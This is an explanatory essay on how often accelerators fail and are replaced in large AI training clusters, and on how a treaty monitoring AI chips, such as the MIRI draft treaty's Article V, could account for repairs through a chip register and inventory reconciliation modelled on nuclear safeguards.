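# Hardware failures, repairs and chip replacement in AI clusters monitored under a treaty

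## Why repairs matter to an agreement that monitors AI chips

Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised processors that work together on one calculation for weeks or months. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor this work, and most of the proposals start from the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that states can place checkable controls on processors more easily than on data or algorithms because processors are physical assets. But processors also break. In a large cluster some part fails nearly every day, and sometimes a technician has to replace it. An agreement whose checks depend on hardware staying where it is has to allow for such replacements.

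### From chip to building

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, with its attached memory. Several accelerators sit on a tray, which a technician can slide out of a rack, a cabinet that supplies its trays with power, cooling and network connections. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 of these trays with four accelerators each, 72 in all. To reach one faulty accelerator, a technician will often pull out three healthy ones on the same tray.

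Short, very fast links join the accelerators within a rack. A second network of switches and optical fibre joins the racks to one another, and a separate connection links the cluster to the outside world. The building mostly supplies electricity and removes heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common accelerator of the early 2020s, draw about 130 megawatts.

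Training is usually synchronous. Each accelerator works on its own share of a batch of data or holds its own slice of the model. The accelerators combine their results after each batch, and the essay *If you can't trust then verify* explains that every machine must wait until all the results are in. One accelerator that stops responding can therefore leave thousands of healthy ones idle, and after a short wait the run halts. If the failed accelerator held the cluster's only copy of a slice of the model, that slice is lost as well.

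Checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys. The cluster periodically saves the whole state of the run to storage: the model's parameters, the running values that the training algorithm keeps for each of them, and the position in the data. After a failure, the operators bring in a spare machine and load the last checkpoint, and the cluster repeats whatever it had computed since. Suppose, for illustration, that a run uses 10,000 accelerators and saves a checkpoint every half hour. A failure at a random moment then destroys 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 accelerator-hours, and each minute of downtime wastes about 167 more.

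Newer training methods divide the machines into groups that train separately and exchange results only occasionally, so a fault in one group need not immediately stop the others. Designers of verification schemes have mixed feelings about these methods because they also let several small data centres act as one large one.

### What the parties might promise and how inspectors would check

The host is the state or company whose cluster is monitored, and the inspectorate is the body that checks compliance for the other parties. Much of the literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier.

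A host might have to declare where its chips are, submit to a count of them, and accept limits on their use. The hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would confine the most capable chips to production sites, data centres, storage and elimination facilities, or time-limited transit between them. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of chips and their locations, which inspectors test by looking for a random sample of the entries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision.

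Inspectors can visit data centres today, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps in monitoring. Installed equipment would have to cover those gaps.

- A seal is a tag, wire or label that nobody should be able to remove and put back without leaving a trace. On a rack door or a tray, a broken seal is evidence that somebody has been inside.
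- Cameras would watch the racks for chips that someone removes, adds or modifies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, already uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes.
- Exit controls, or "perimeter and portal monitoring" in arms control, leave a site with a few guarded openings where both sides can check what passes. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles that left certain factories and were large enough to carry a relevant missile.
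- A network tap captures the data that crosses a cable. In the design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, taps on every link to the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not disclose the contents. The inspectorate can later demand the original data for a confidential check against the fingerprint.

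The physical devices are all familiar technology. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. The electronic methods are less mature. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get around both security features inside chips and external devices such as taps and power sensors.

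### Where repair and monitoring collide

This monitoring equipment works best when nothing moves. Inspectors can easily check that a seal is intact and the cables are unchanged, and they should investigate any difference. But the host has to open racks, pull out trays, plug in new parts and send old ones away, so a lawful repair involves nearly every event that the seals and cameras are meant to detect. If inspectors treat each of these events as an alarm, they will have more alarms than they can handle, but if they get used to accepting repairs without scrutiny, repairs become an obvious cover for cheating.

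One risk is diversion, the secret transfer of declared hardware to an undeclared place or use, and even a small amount of hardware would matter. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, about 130 H100s could do it in three months. By Nvidia's published speeds, one GB200 accelerator is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, so 13 trays, less than a full rack, could also do it in three months.

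Chips that have left the site are also hard to find again. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared methods of detecting hidden facilities and concluded that satellites reliably detect only those above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment. Monitoring therefore relies heavily on checks made when a chip leaves its rack. The missile precedent is of limited help with these checks because its inspectors looked for objects that needed a large vehicle, whereas one person can carry an accelerator.

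Repairs also give someone the chance to alter equipment that stays on site. While a machine is open, a technician could connect an extra cable or fit a replacement part with a hidden transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the site is under physical monitoring and that no accelerator has a link to the outside except through their device. They do not address how to detect secret communication devices. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limits on bandwidth, for example 128 chips with fast links to one another but a connection to everything else that is too slow for training. A few wrongly plugged cables could undo such a limit.

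The host also has reason to be suspicious, because an inspector beside an open machine might learn secrets or tamper with something. The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility.

The remaining risk is delay to lawful work, and its size depends on what the agreement permits. The risk would be fairly modest under the draft treaty, which bans the largest training runs, where a single fault idles the most machines. On the commentary's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. Most of the remaining work would be inference, which means running finished models for users. Operators normally spread inference over many copies of a model, so a failed machine stops only one copy. Baker and colleagues consider a different rule, under which developers could keep training frontier models but would have to test them before wide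 deployment. Huge synchronous runs would then be lawful, and a slow repair procedure could cause the host serious delays.

### Article V of the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, contains provisions that would govern repairs, although it does not present them as rules on repairs. They are in Article V, on chip consolidation, which applies to every "covered chip cluster". Article II defines this as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more total computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,280 gigabytes). Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has connected them to perform workloads together.

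The threshold of 16 H100s is low. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building exceed the limit, as would two trays from a GB200 rack, since each GB200 accelerator is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. On a plain reading, a shelf of spares can also be a covered cluster, because the definition includes any set of chips, whether or not they are installed.

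Each party would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and give a register of those clusters to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, along with serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The party would have to update it at least every 90 days.

Under paragraph 6, a party must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The technical body must approve the transfer first, and inspectors may observe it. Article VI adds a presumption of approval for transfers within and between member states, but the notice period still applies. A party may report a transfer afterwards only in a safety or security emergency, and a stalled training run would be unlikely to qualify.

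Under paragraph 7, broken, defective, surplus or decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction. No party may destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell their components without express permission. Without these rules, a host could write off good chips as broken and drop them from the count. But the rules also mean that broken chips must stay registered and guarded until someone certifies their destruction, using methods that the draft leaves to a future annex.

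Neither Article V nor its commentary mentions repair, and "transfer" is not among the twenty terms that Article II defines. How long repairs take would depend on what the word means. If it means any movement of a chip, a host that needed one replacement a day (an assumed rate) would have fourteen requests pending at any time, and each failed part would take two weeks to replace. If it means movement between sites, a technician could fetch a tray from a storeroom in the same facility straight away. The 14 days would then apply to deliveries of new spares, which a host can plan, and to faulty boards returned to the manufacturer.

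The second reading fits better with the surrounding text, which refers to transport hubs and to coordinating routing and receipt. It is also the only reading that would let a large cluster run normally. But it leaves no specific rule for the exchange inside the building. Article VII provides for continuous on-site verification, possibly with inspectors and cameras, but Article V does not specify who must be present when a rack is open or how the register should track daily changes between its 90-day updates.

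### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind is in force, and talks between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to such a treaty, have not come close to this level of detail. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* lists the plan for government talks on AI among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders signed nothing on AI there.

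In September, the US and China agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In November, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The reported terms of the two agreements don't include chip counts, data centre inspections or a procedure for repairs.

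Technical preparation has gone somewhat further. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre. American and Chinese researchers have begun to write about the subject together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, finds that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

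Repair has received little attention in research on these agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals into 34 categories, from on-site inspectors to the monitoring of researchers' employment, and none of the categories is maintenance, repair or replacement. This evidence is indirect, because measures in a broad category such as "chip location registry" may well cover spare parts. However, the chip-tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient follows each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a controlled facility, with no separate step for a chip that later fails and has to be removed.

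## How often hardware fails and how much of it is replaced

Published figures on hardware failure in AI clusters range from less than half a per cent of chips a year to one failure every 18 minutes. Much of that range comes from operators counting different things. An interruption is any event that stops a training run, whether or not anybody has to touch the hardware. A server goes out for repair when its operators stop giving it work so that they can test, reset or fix it. In a physical replacement, a technician removes a part and installs another. The host loses time in all three cases, but only the replacement of an accelerator changes the register of declared chips and provides a lawful reason to take a chip out of the building.

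*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory error on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, that took a server out of service for about 19 hours, though no chip was moved. In November 2024, an H100 had a double-bit error, which the chip's built-in correction can detect but not fix. A user's job that had been running for almost 23 hours failed. The server took no new work until a reset completed the chip's repair of its own memory.

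### Interruptions of a training run

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by a company that makes software for running clusters, restates the totals: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Readers who discussed the run under an article by Tom's Hardware listed the causes. Meta put 148 of the interruptions down to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in their high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Dividing by the number of chips and scaling from 54 days to a year gives two annual rates:

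- GPU faults only: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1% a year
- GPU and memory faults: 220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

The 9.1% is based on counts of stopped runs, so it can overstate the share of its chips that Meta would have had to replace in a year. A chip that fails, restarts and fails again is counted each time, and many faults vanish after a restart. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two measurements of how often training could resume on the same hardware with no reset, repair or replacement. The share was 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The count can also understate replacements, because a chip that fails during testing or in an idle spare server doesn't stop a run.

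*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, the Llama 3 run had 3.8 by the same measure, so interruptions in Meta's training have become less frequent. The table gives the paper's count for each cause. The last column is a calculation that scales the rate of 2.3 up to 100,000 chips in servers of eight and assumes that the mix of causes stays the same.

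| Cause | Interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs | Share | Scaled to 100,000 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% | 2,400 |
| PCIe devices (parts on a server's internal connections) | 122 | 18.0% | 1,900 |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% | 940 |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% | 770 |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% | 740 |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | 650 |
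| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% | 600 |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% | 590 |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | 570 |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | 560 |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% | 460 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% | 120 |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | 110 |
| Server memory | 2 | 0.3% | 30 |
| Cooling | 2 | 0.3% | 30 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensors | 1 | 0.2% | 15 |

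Meta attributes 78% of these interruptions to hardware. Faulty GPU computation has fallen from the top cause to the fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixes for particular faults and aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory is now the top cause. Together, faulty computation and high-bandwidth memory cause about 3,200 interruptions a year on 100,000 chips, a rate of 3.2%. The equivalent rate for Llama 3 was 9.1%, so even if every such interruption had required a new chip, the newer job would have replaced chips at only about a third of Llama 3's rate.

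Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, use a round number of similar size in their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*. They argue that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. The arithmetic works if 0.01% is a daily rate, which is about 3.7% a year. They offer the figure as a rule of thumb and don't separate out failures that a reset would fix.

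For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a much higher rate, one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. At their own rate for the smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster that size with eight GPUs per server would have 12,500 servers and about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so its origin is unclear. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier projection of one failure every 0.23 hours on 131,072 GPUs. That also scales to 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so Salpekar and colleagues' figure may be a projection of the same kind.

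The gap could also have a physical cause. Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings and needs extra layers of switches, so failures may grow faster than the number of chips. Lablup cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that falls in between, at roughly one failure every 30 minutes. A host would need to know which figure is right before deciding how many standby servers to keep. An inspector at the exit would learn little from any of these figures, because most interruptions end without anyone moving a chip.

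### Servers taken out for repair

Fewer operators publish how often servers go out for repair. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping AI services running at Huawei, cites earlier research in which 2 to 5% of servers had a hardware failure each month. Meta's newer rate is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 7 per 100 servers a month. Hardware caused about 5.5 of those 7, which is close to the upper end of the earlier range.

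At a failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month, or 8 to 21 a day. If technicians replaced one of the server's eight chips after each failure, they would replace 3,000 to 7,500 chips a year, or 3 to 7.5% of the chips in the cluster. This assumption is generous, because the fault may be in the server's memory, drives, network cards or power supply, and a reset may fix it anyway.

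Operators also remove servers that have nothing wrong with them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs quick tests to find a faulty server. If the tests cannot identify it, the system evicts a whole group of servers that were working on related parts of the model, and training continues on others. Most of the evicted servers may be healthy. This is reasonable because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle while engineers looked for the faulty server, but it makes the number of evicted servers a poor guide to the number of broken ones.

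The same paper shows that incident counts are a poor guide to chip failures. In three months, ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. The largest group was 19,968 errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. There were 188 GPU memory errors and 76 cases of an unavailable GPU, together about 0.5% of the total. A different ByteDance classification, from a monitoring system called Minder, attributes 38.9% of failures to memory errors, according to the breakdown that Lablup reproduces. The two classifications cover different kinds of events. Wan and colleagues include almost 10,000 deliberate restarts, as well as ordinary problems such as full disks, while Minder's categories are mostly machine faults.

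Software bugs can also produce errors that look like hardware faults. Wan and colleagues traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure. An operator who replaced a GPU after each case would have discarded dozens of working ones.

On Delta, servers with A100s (the generation before the H100) were available 99.4% of the time on average, and servers with H100s were available 99.3% of the time. At those rates, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 75 to 90 out of service at any moment. Most of them would return to service with the same chips.

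### Chips physically replaced

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year across Delta's 1,056 GPUs. The underlying study gives the counts from which to check it. Cui and colleagues followed 448 A100s for 895 days, during which the staff replaced four because they would not start up. They followed 608 H100s for 146 days, and the staff replaced two because of memory errors that the chips could not correct or work around. In chip-years (one chip in operation for one year), the rates are:

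- A100s: 4 replacements in 1,099 chip-years, or 0.36% a year
- H100s: 2 replacements in 243 chip-years, or 0.82% a year
- Both together: 6 replacements in 1,342 chip-years, or 0.45% a year

The figure is therefore correct, but it is based on only six replaced chips. If replacements occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.16% to 0.97% a year. For the H100s alone, it is 0.1% to 3%.

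Delta's chips were also used fairly lightly and kept cool. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept their mean temperatures at 40°C and 37°C. In the training cluster that Lablup studied, utilisation stayed above 99% during stable training, and jobs that used nearly the whole cluster occupied 97% of the time. Delta's staff noticed that one common type of error tended to accompany heavy machine-learning benchmarks, and the 0.45% rate is probably too low for a cluster that trains large models around the clock, though wear may not rise in proportion to use. The rate also excludes chips that staff replaced before Delta opened to users.

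*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defends random return requests, in which an authority asks an owner to send in particular chips at short notice to prove that it still has them. It argues that owners already replace about nine of every 2,000 chips a year, so a few more removals would make little difference. A rate this low weakens the argument, because recalling just 1% of chips a year would add 20 removals to those nine. Recalls would be a small addition only if they were very rare or if the true replacement rate were much higher.

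Over the same period, Delta logged 14,821 critical errors on its A100s and 1,821 on its H100s, which together come to nearly 2,800 errors for each chip replaced. Many of these errors came from software or drivers, and one faulty chip can produce a long series of errors.

Less data is available on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Lablup's cluster of 504 Blackwell B200s, in 63 servers of eight, had 17 failure events in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day. That is about twice Meta's rate, but the sample is far smaller. The operators replaced at least one GPU. One replacement in 76 chip-years would be 1.3% a year, but a single event is consistent with almost any rate up to about 7%.

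After one hardware replacement in the same cluster, nobody renewed the GPU software licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin. Automatic restarts failed for hours because the job was short of machines. A chip register that lagged behind repairs could delay a run in much the same way.

These B200s sat in conventional servers. Public evidence on the GB200 NVL72 rack is mostly qualitative. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the copper backplane joining the rack's accelerators was still unreliable after long trial operation, that operators lacked good tools for diagnosing it, and that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on such racks. They expected rapid improvement, so their account of a product in its first year may not apply well to the racks running now.

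### What decides whether a chip stays

High-bandwidth memory stores data in rows of cells, and each chip has spare rows. When the built-in error correction cannot fix an error, the chip marks the damaged row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. This process, called row remapping, repairs the chip without anyone opening the server, and an A100 or H100 can do it up to 512 times. If remapping fails, the chip can still block off the damaged area and end only the program that was using it. Cui and colleagues estimate that one of these two methods limited the damage from 92% of uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s.

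GPUs can run out of spare memory rows. Lablup cites Nvidia's guidance that eight uncorrectable remappings in one bank, a subdivision of the memory, trigger a failure flag, after which the GPU needs replacing. Delta's A100s had 34 uncorrectable errors in 895 days and remapped the row every time. Its H100s had 24 in 146 days, and the remapping failed in eight cases. Per chip, such errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100 having more memory (96 gigabytes against 40) but no more permitted remappings. If memory keeps growing faster than the number of spare rows, more chips will need replacing for this reason.

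Operators still have some discretion over when to replace a chip. Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to remap, so one failure doesn't necessarily lead to a replacement. The H100s had eight failures but only two replacements, and a more cautious operator might have replaced more of them. Two honest hosts with identical hardware could therefore report quite different replacement rates.

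A reset or reboot fixes many faults outside the memory. Delta's A100s had 3,857 errors in the small processor that manages the rest of the GPU, each requiring a reset or attention from the staff. The H100s had three. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to better driver software and a design that joins the GPU closely to the server's main processor, so at least part of the improvement did not require new chips.

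In other cases a technician has to open the server but may not have to replace anything. Nvidia's driver logs that a GPU has "fallen off the bus" when the server can no longer communicate with it. The cause is often a loose connection to the motherboard, or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling. Pushing the board back into place may fix the fault. Such a repair is awkward for inspectors because it breaks a seal and exposes chips but leaves the register unchanged.

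Error codes also don't always warn that a chip is about to fail. One of Lablup's B200s remapped 254 memory rows in 55 days, all for errors that the hardware had corrected itself. Nvidia advises operators to ignore corrected errors, and the driver never logged a fault. Then the server stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it. An inspector checking the error log would have found no grounds for the replacement under Nvidia's guidance.

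Failures also cluster in a few machines. The 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors, including silent data corruption (a hardware fault that gives wrong results without raising an error), came from seven servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs, though operators had excluded some servers only because they suspected they were slow. One server in that cluster produced three of the ten failures for which error codes identified a time and place.

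Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, used this pattern to rank servers by risk in a production cluster with thousands of GPUs. They found that the exact moment of a failure was practically unpredictable, but that past failures identified the risky servers well. The 5% of servers ranked riskiest had 64% of later failures, compared with 21% for the same share of servers picked by the operator's existing system.

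Because some chips fail repeatedly, a host that quickly replaces suspect chips will replace more of them but have fewer interruptions. If an agreement made each replacement slow or expensive, the same host might keep suspect chips in service longer and have more interruptions.

Failure rates also vary with the hardware's age. They often follow a "bathtub" curve, starting high as defective parts fail, staying low for years, and rising again as parts wear out. During Delta's testing phase, the whole system had a critical error every 0.15 hours on average, compared with every 1.4 hours on the A100s once it was in operation. The error rate showed no clear trend during the operating period, so the data don't show how wear affects chips at the end of their lives.

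*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers the testing phase in more detail. It considers 848 GPUs, some of them a less powerful model. Most of the severe memory errors occurred during testing and affected a handful of chips. Six had double-bit errors and four had failed remappings, possibly with some overlap, and the staff "likely replaced" them. Six to ten chips out of 848 is 0.7 to 1.2%, more than a year's worth of replacements at the later rate. A new cluster of 100,000 chips with the same share of early failures would lose roughly 710 to 1,180 before it began regular work. Inspectors would therefore face many replacements while they were still compiling the first register and learning the site.

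### Network, optical and storage parts

Many repairs don't involve an accelerator. In Meta's table, network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions and solid-state drives caused 4.4%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, these two categories would cause about 1,000 interruptions a year. ByteDance's incident table lists 1,599 errors in InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting servers, and 47 disk faults. In the Minder classification that Lablup reproduces, network cards that servers could no longer detect caused 5.7% of failures, and active optical cables, which have light sources and sensors built into their ends, caused 0.9%.

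As with chips, these figures do not count replaced parts. Meta traced a growing number of drive failures to a firmware bug that locked the drives into read-only mode, which new firmware should fix without replacing the drives. Error counts for the links between GPUs inside a server are not counts of replacements either. Delta recorded 1,922 link errors on its A100s and none on its H100s. The staff regarded most of the A100 errors as harmless, although about half of them coincided with a failed job.

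An agreement that counted only accelerators could let other parts pass freely, but inspectors would still need to check new cards and cables for hidden transmitters and forbidden bandwidth. A failed drive may also still hold the host's model. In an NVL72 rack, a technician may need to pull out several trays of working chips to find a bad link in the backplane. Inspectors would therefore see equipment opened considerably more often than chips replaced, perhaps several times as often if the true replacement rate is near the bottom of the range.

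### Low and high cases for 100,000 chips

No operator of a very large training cluster reports a replacement rate in these studies, so an inspection plan has to use a range. For 100,000 chips, the low estimate is 450 replacements a year, based on Delta's annual rate of 0.45%. It assumes that chips under heavy training fail no more often than lightly used ones at a university. The high estimate is about 9,000 a year, based on an annual rate of 9.1%. That rate counts as a replacement each of the 220 interruptions that Meta attributed to GPUs and their memory during the Llama 3 run.

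The true figure for a mature cluster probably lies well inside that range. At the rates in Meta's newer data, a cluster of this size would have about 3,200 GPU and memory interruptions a year. If a plain restart resolved 22.7% to 73% of them, the two measurements that Kim and colleagues cite, about 900 to 2,500 would remain, and resets would fix some of those. Delta's H100 data alone would suggest about 820. One or two thousand replacements a year is a reasonable guess, but it combines rates from different companies, chips and definitions of failure.

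A repair procedure should nevertheless cope with both extremes. One designed for 450 replacements could fail if a new generation of chips arrived with a serious defect. Under one designed for 9,000, a host might secretly remove a few hundred chips without being noticed, because so many removals would be treated as normal. Replacements could also exceed 9,000 for a while because of a bad batch or during the testing phase of a new cluster.

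The annual rates in the table below come from the calculations above, and the other figures are calculated from those rates. The row on trays assumes that a technician removes a whole four-chip tray for each failed chip. The last row applies the strict reading of the draft treaty's Article V, under which every movement of a chip needs 14 days' notice.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Six replacements on Delta | 220 Llama 3 interruptions, each treated as a replacement |
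| Share of chips replaced per year | 0.45% | About 9% |
| Chips replaced per year | 450 | About 9,000 |
| Chips replaced per day, on average | 1.2 | 25 |
| Average time between replacements | 19 hours | 58 minutes |
| Chips leaving their racks per year, if whole trays come out | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| Requests pending at any time under a 14-day notice rule | 17 | 345 |

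## Keeping an account of every chip

On the estimates above, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace between 1 and 25 of them on an average day. To tell a lawful removal from a diversion, inspectors need to know where each chip should be. They have to get this information from the chip register, the agreed list of every declared chip with its identifier, location and status. The register must stay correct while parts move between racks, storerooms and repair shops.

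The draft treaty's minimum of one update every 90 days would be too slow to keep an account of every chip. If 120 chips fail each month, which is in the middle of the plausible range, and technicians remove a four-chip tray for each failure, about 1,440 chips would leave their racks between updates. A register for a working cluster therefore needs a new entry each time a chip moves.

### Six statuses

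The draft treaty has no list of statuses for a chip. Six would cover most of what happens to one during repairs.

| Status | Event that permits the change | What the register should record |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | A technician fits the tray in a rack and each chip attests to its identity | Rack position and seal number |
| Spare | Inspectors check a new delivery, or a test clears a tray that came out of a rack | Storeroom shelf and result of the check |
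| Awaiting repair | A technician takes the tray out of its rack | Time, reason and former position |
| In transit | A shipment leaves the site or the manufacturer | Waybill, seal number and expected arrival |
| At the manufacturer | The manufacturer confirms receipt | Date and list of chips received |
| Destroyed | The inspectorate certifies the destruction | Certificate and chip identifiers |

Each chip has exactly one status at a time. The "in transit" status needs a deadline because nobody can count a chip while it is being shipped, and a chip that misses its arrival date should become an open case. The "destroyed" status has to be final. If a chip marked "destroyed" later attests from a working cluster, its destruction certificate was false or somebody has copied its key.

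### One month at a site of 100,000 chips

A site's stock is everything physically there: installed chips, spares and chips awaiting repair. It follows a simple equation:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destructions = closing stock

Moving a chip from a shelf to a rack changes its status but not the number of chips in stock. Shipments between declared places change the count at each place but not the register's total, which changes only when somebody enters a new chip or the inspectorate certifies that one has been destroyed.

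The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume 120 failures in the month, each in a different tray of four.

| | Installed | Spare | Awaiting repair | Total on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 960 | 240 | 101,200 |
| Technicians take out 120 trays | −480 | | +480 | 0 |
| Technicians fit 120 spare trays | +480 | −480 | | 0 |
| Receipts (110 trays) | | +440 | | +440 |
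| Shipments to the manufacturer (100 trays) | | | −400 | −400 |
| Certified destructions (3 trays) | | | −12 | −12 |
| Closing stock according to the register | 100,000 | 920 | 308 | 101,228 |

At the end of the month, the inspectorate compares the register with the chips on site. The installed chips can attest over the site's network without anyone opening a rack. Someone has to check the other 1,228 chips, in 307 trays, by hand. Suppose the count comes to 101,224, four fewer than the register lists. All the installed chips and spares are present, but the repair store holds 76 trays instead of 77.

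The register shows which tray is missing. The tray's last entry says that a technician took it out of a rack on the 17th because of a memory fault and scanned it into the repair store. The inspectors look at every shipment since that date. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a similar check for exports, in which an auditor compares the declared quantities with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the recipient's own log. In this case, the waybill for a shipment on the 22nd lists 25 trays, but the manufacturer logged 26, because somebody packed a tray without scanning it. The site had therefore shipped 404 chips, and the corrected closing stock is 101,224, which matches the count.

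The inspectorate should still confirm that the four chips are at the manufacturer, since log entries and labels can be faked. It should also ask why the exit check let 26 trays through on a waybill for 25. That failure is more worrying than the missed scan, because it would let someone send a tray anywhere. If the manufacturer had logged only 25 trays, one would still be unaccounted for, and the inspectors would review camera recordings and search the site.

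Inspectors have to compare the chip identifiers on the register with those recorded in the count, because matching totals don't rule out a swap. If someone replaces a tray of four good chips with four others, four registered chips are missing from the site and four unregistered ones are present, and these cancel out in the total. Both numbers have to be zero before the account is in order.

### The comparison with nuclear material

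Nuclear inspectors have long worked with the same equation. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check the accounts through on-site measurement, surveillance and verification of the facility's layout, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes. At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures what is physically present. The difference from the books is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

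MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − measured closing stock

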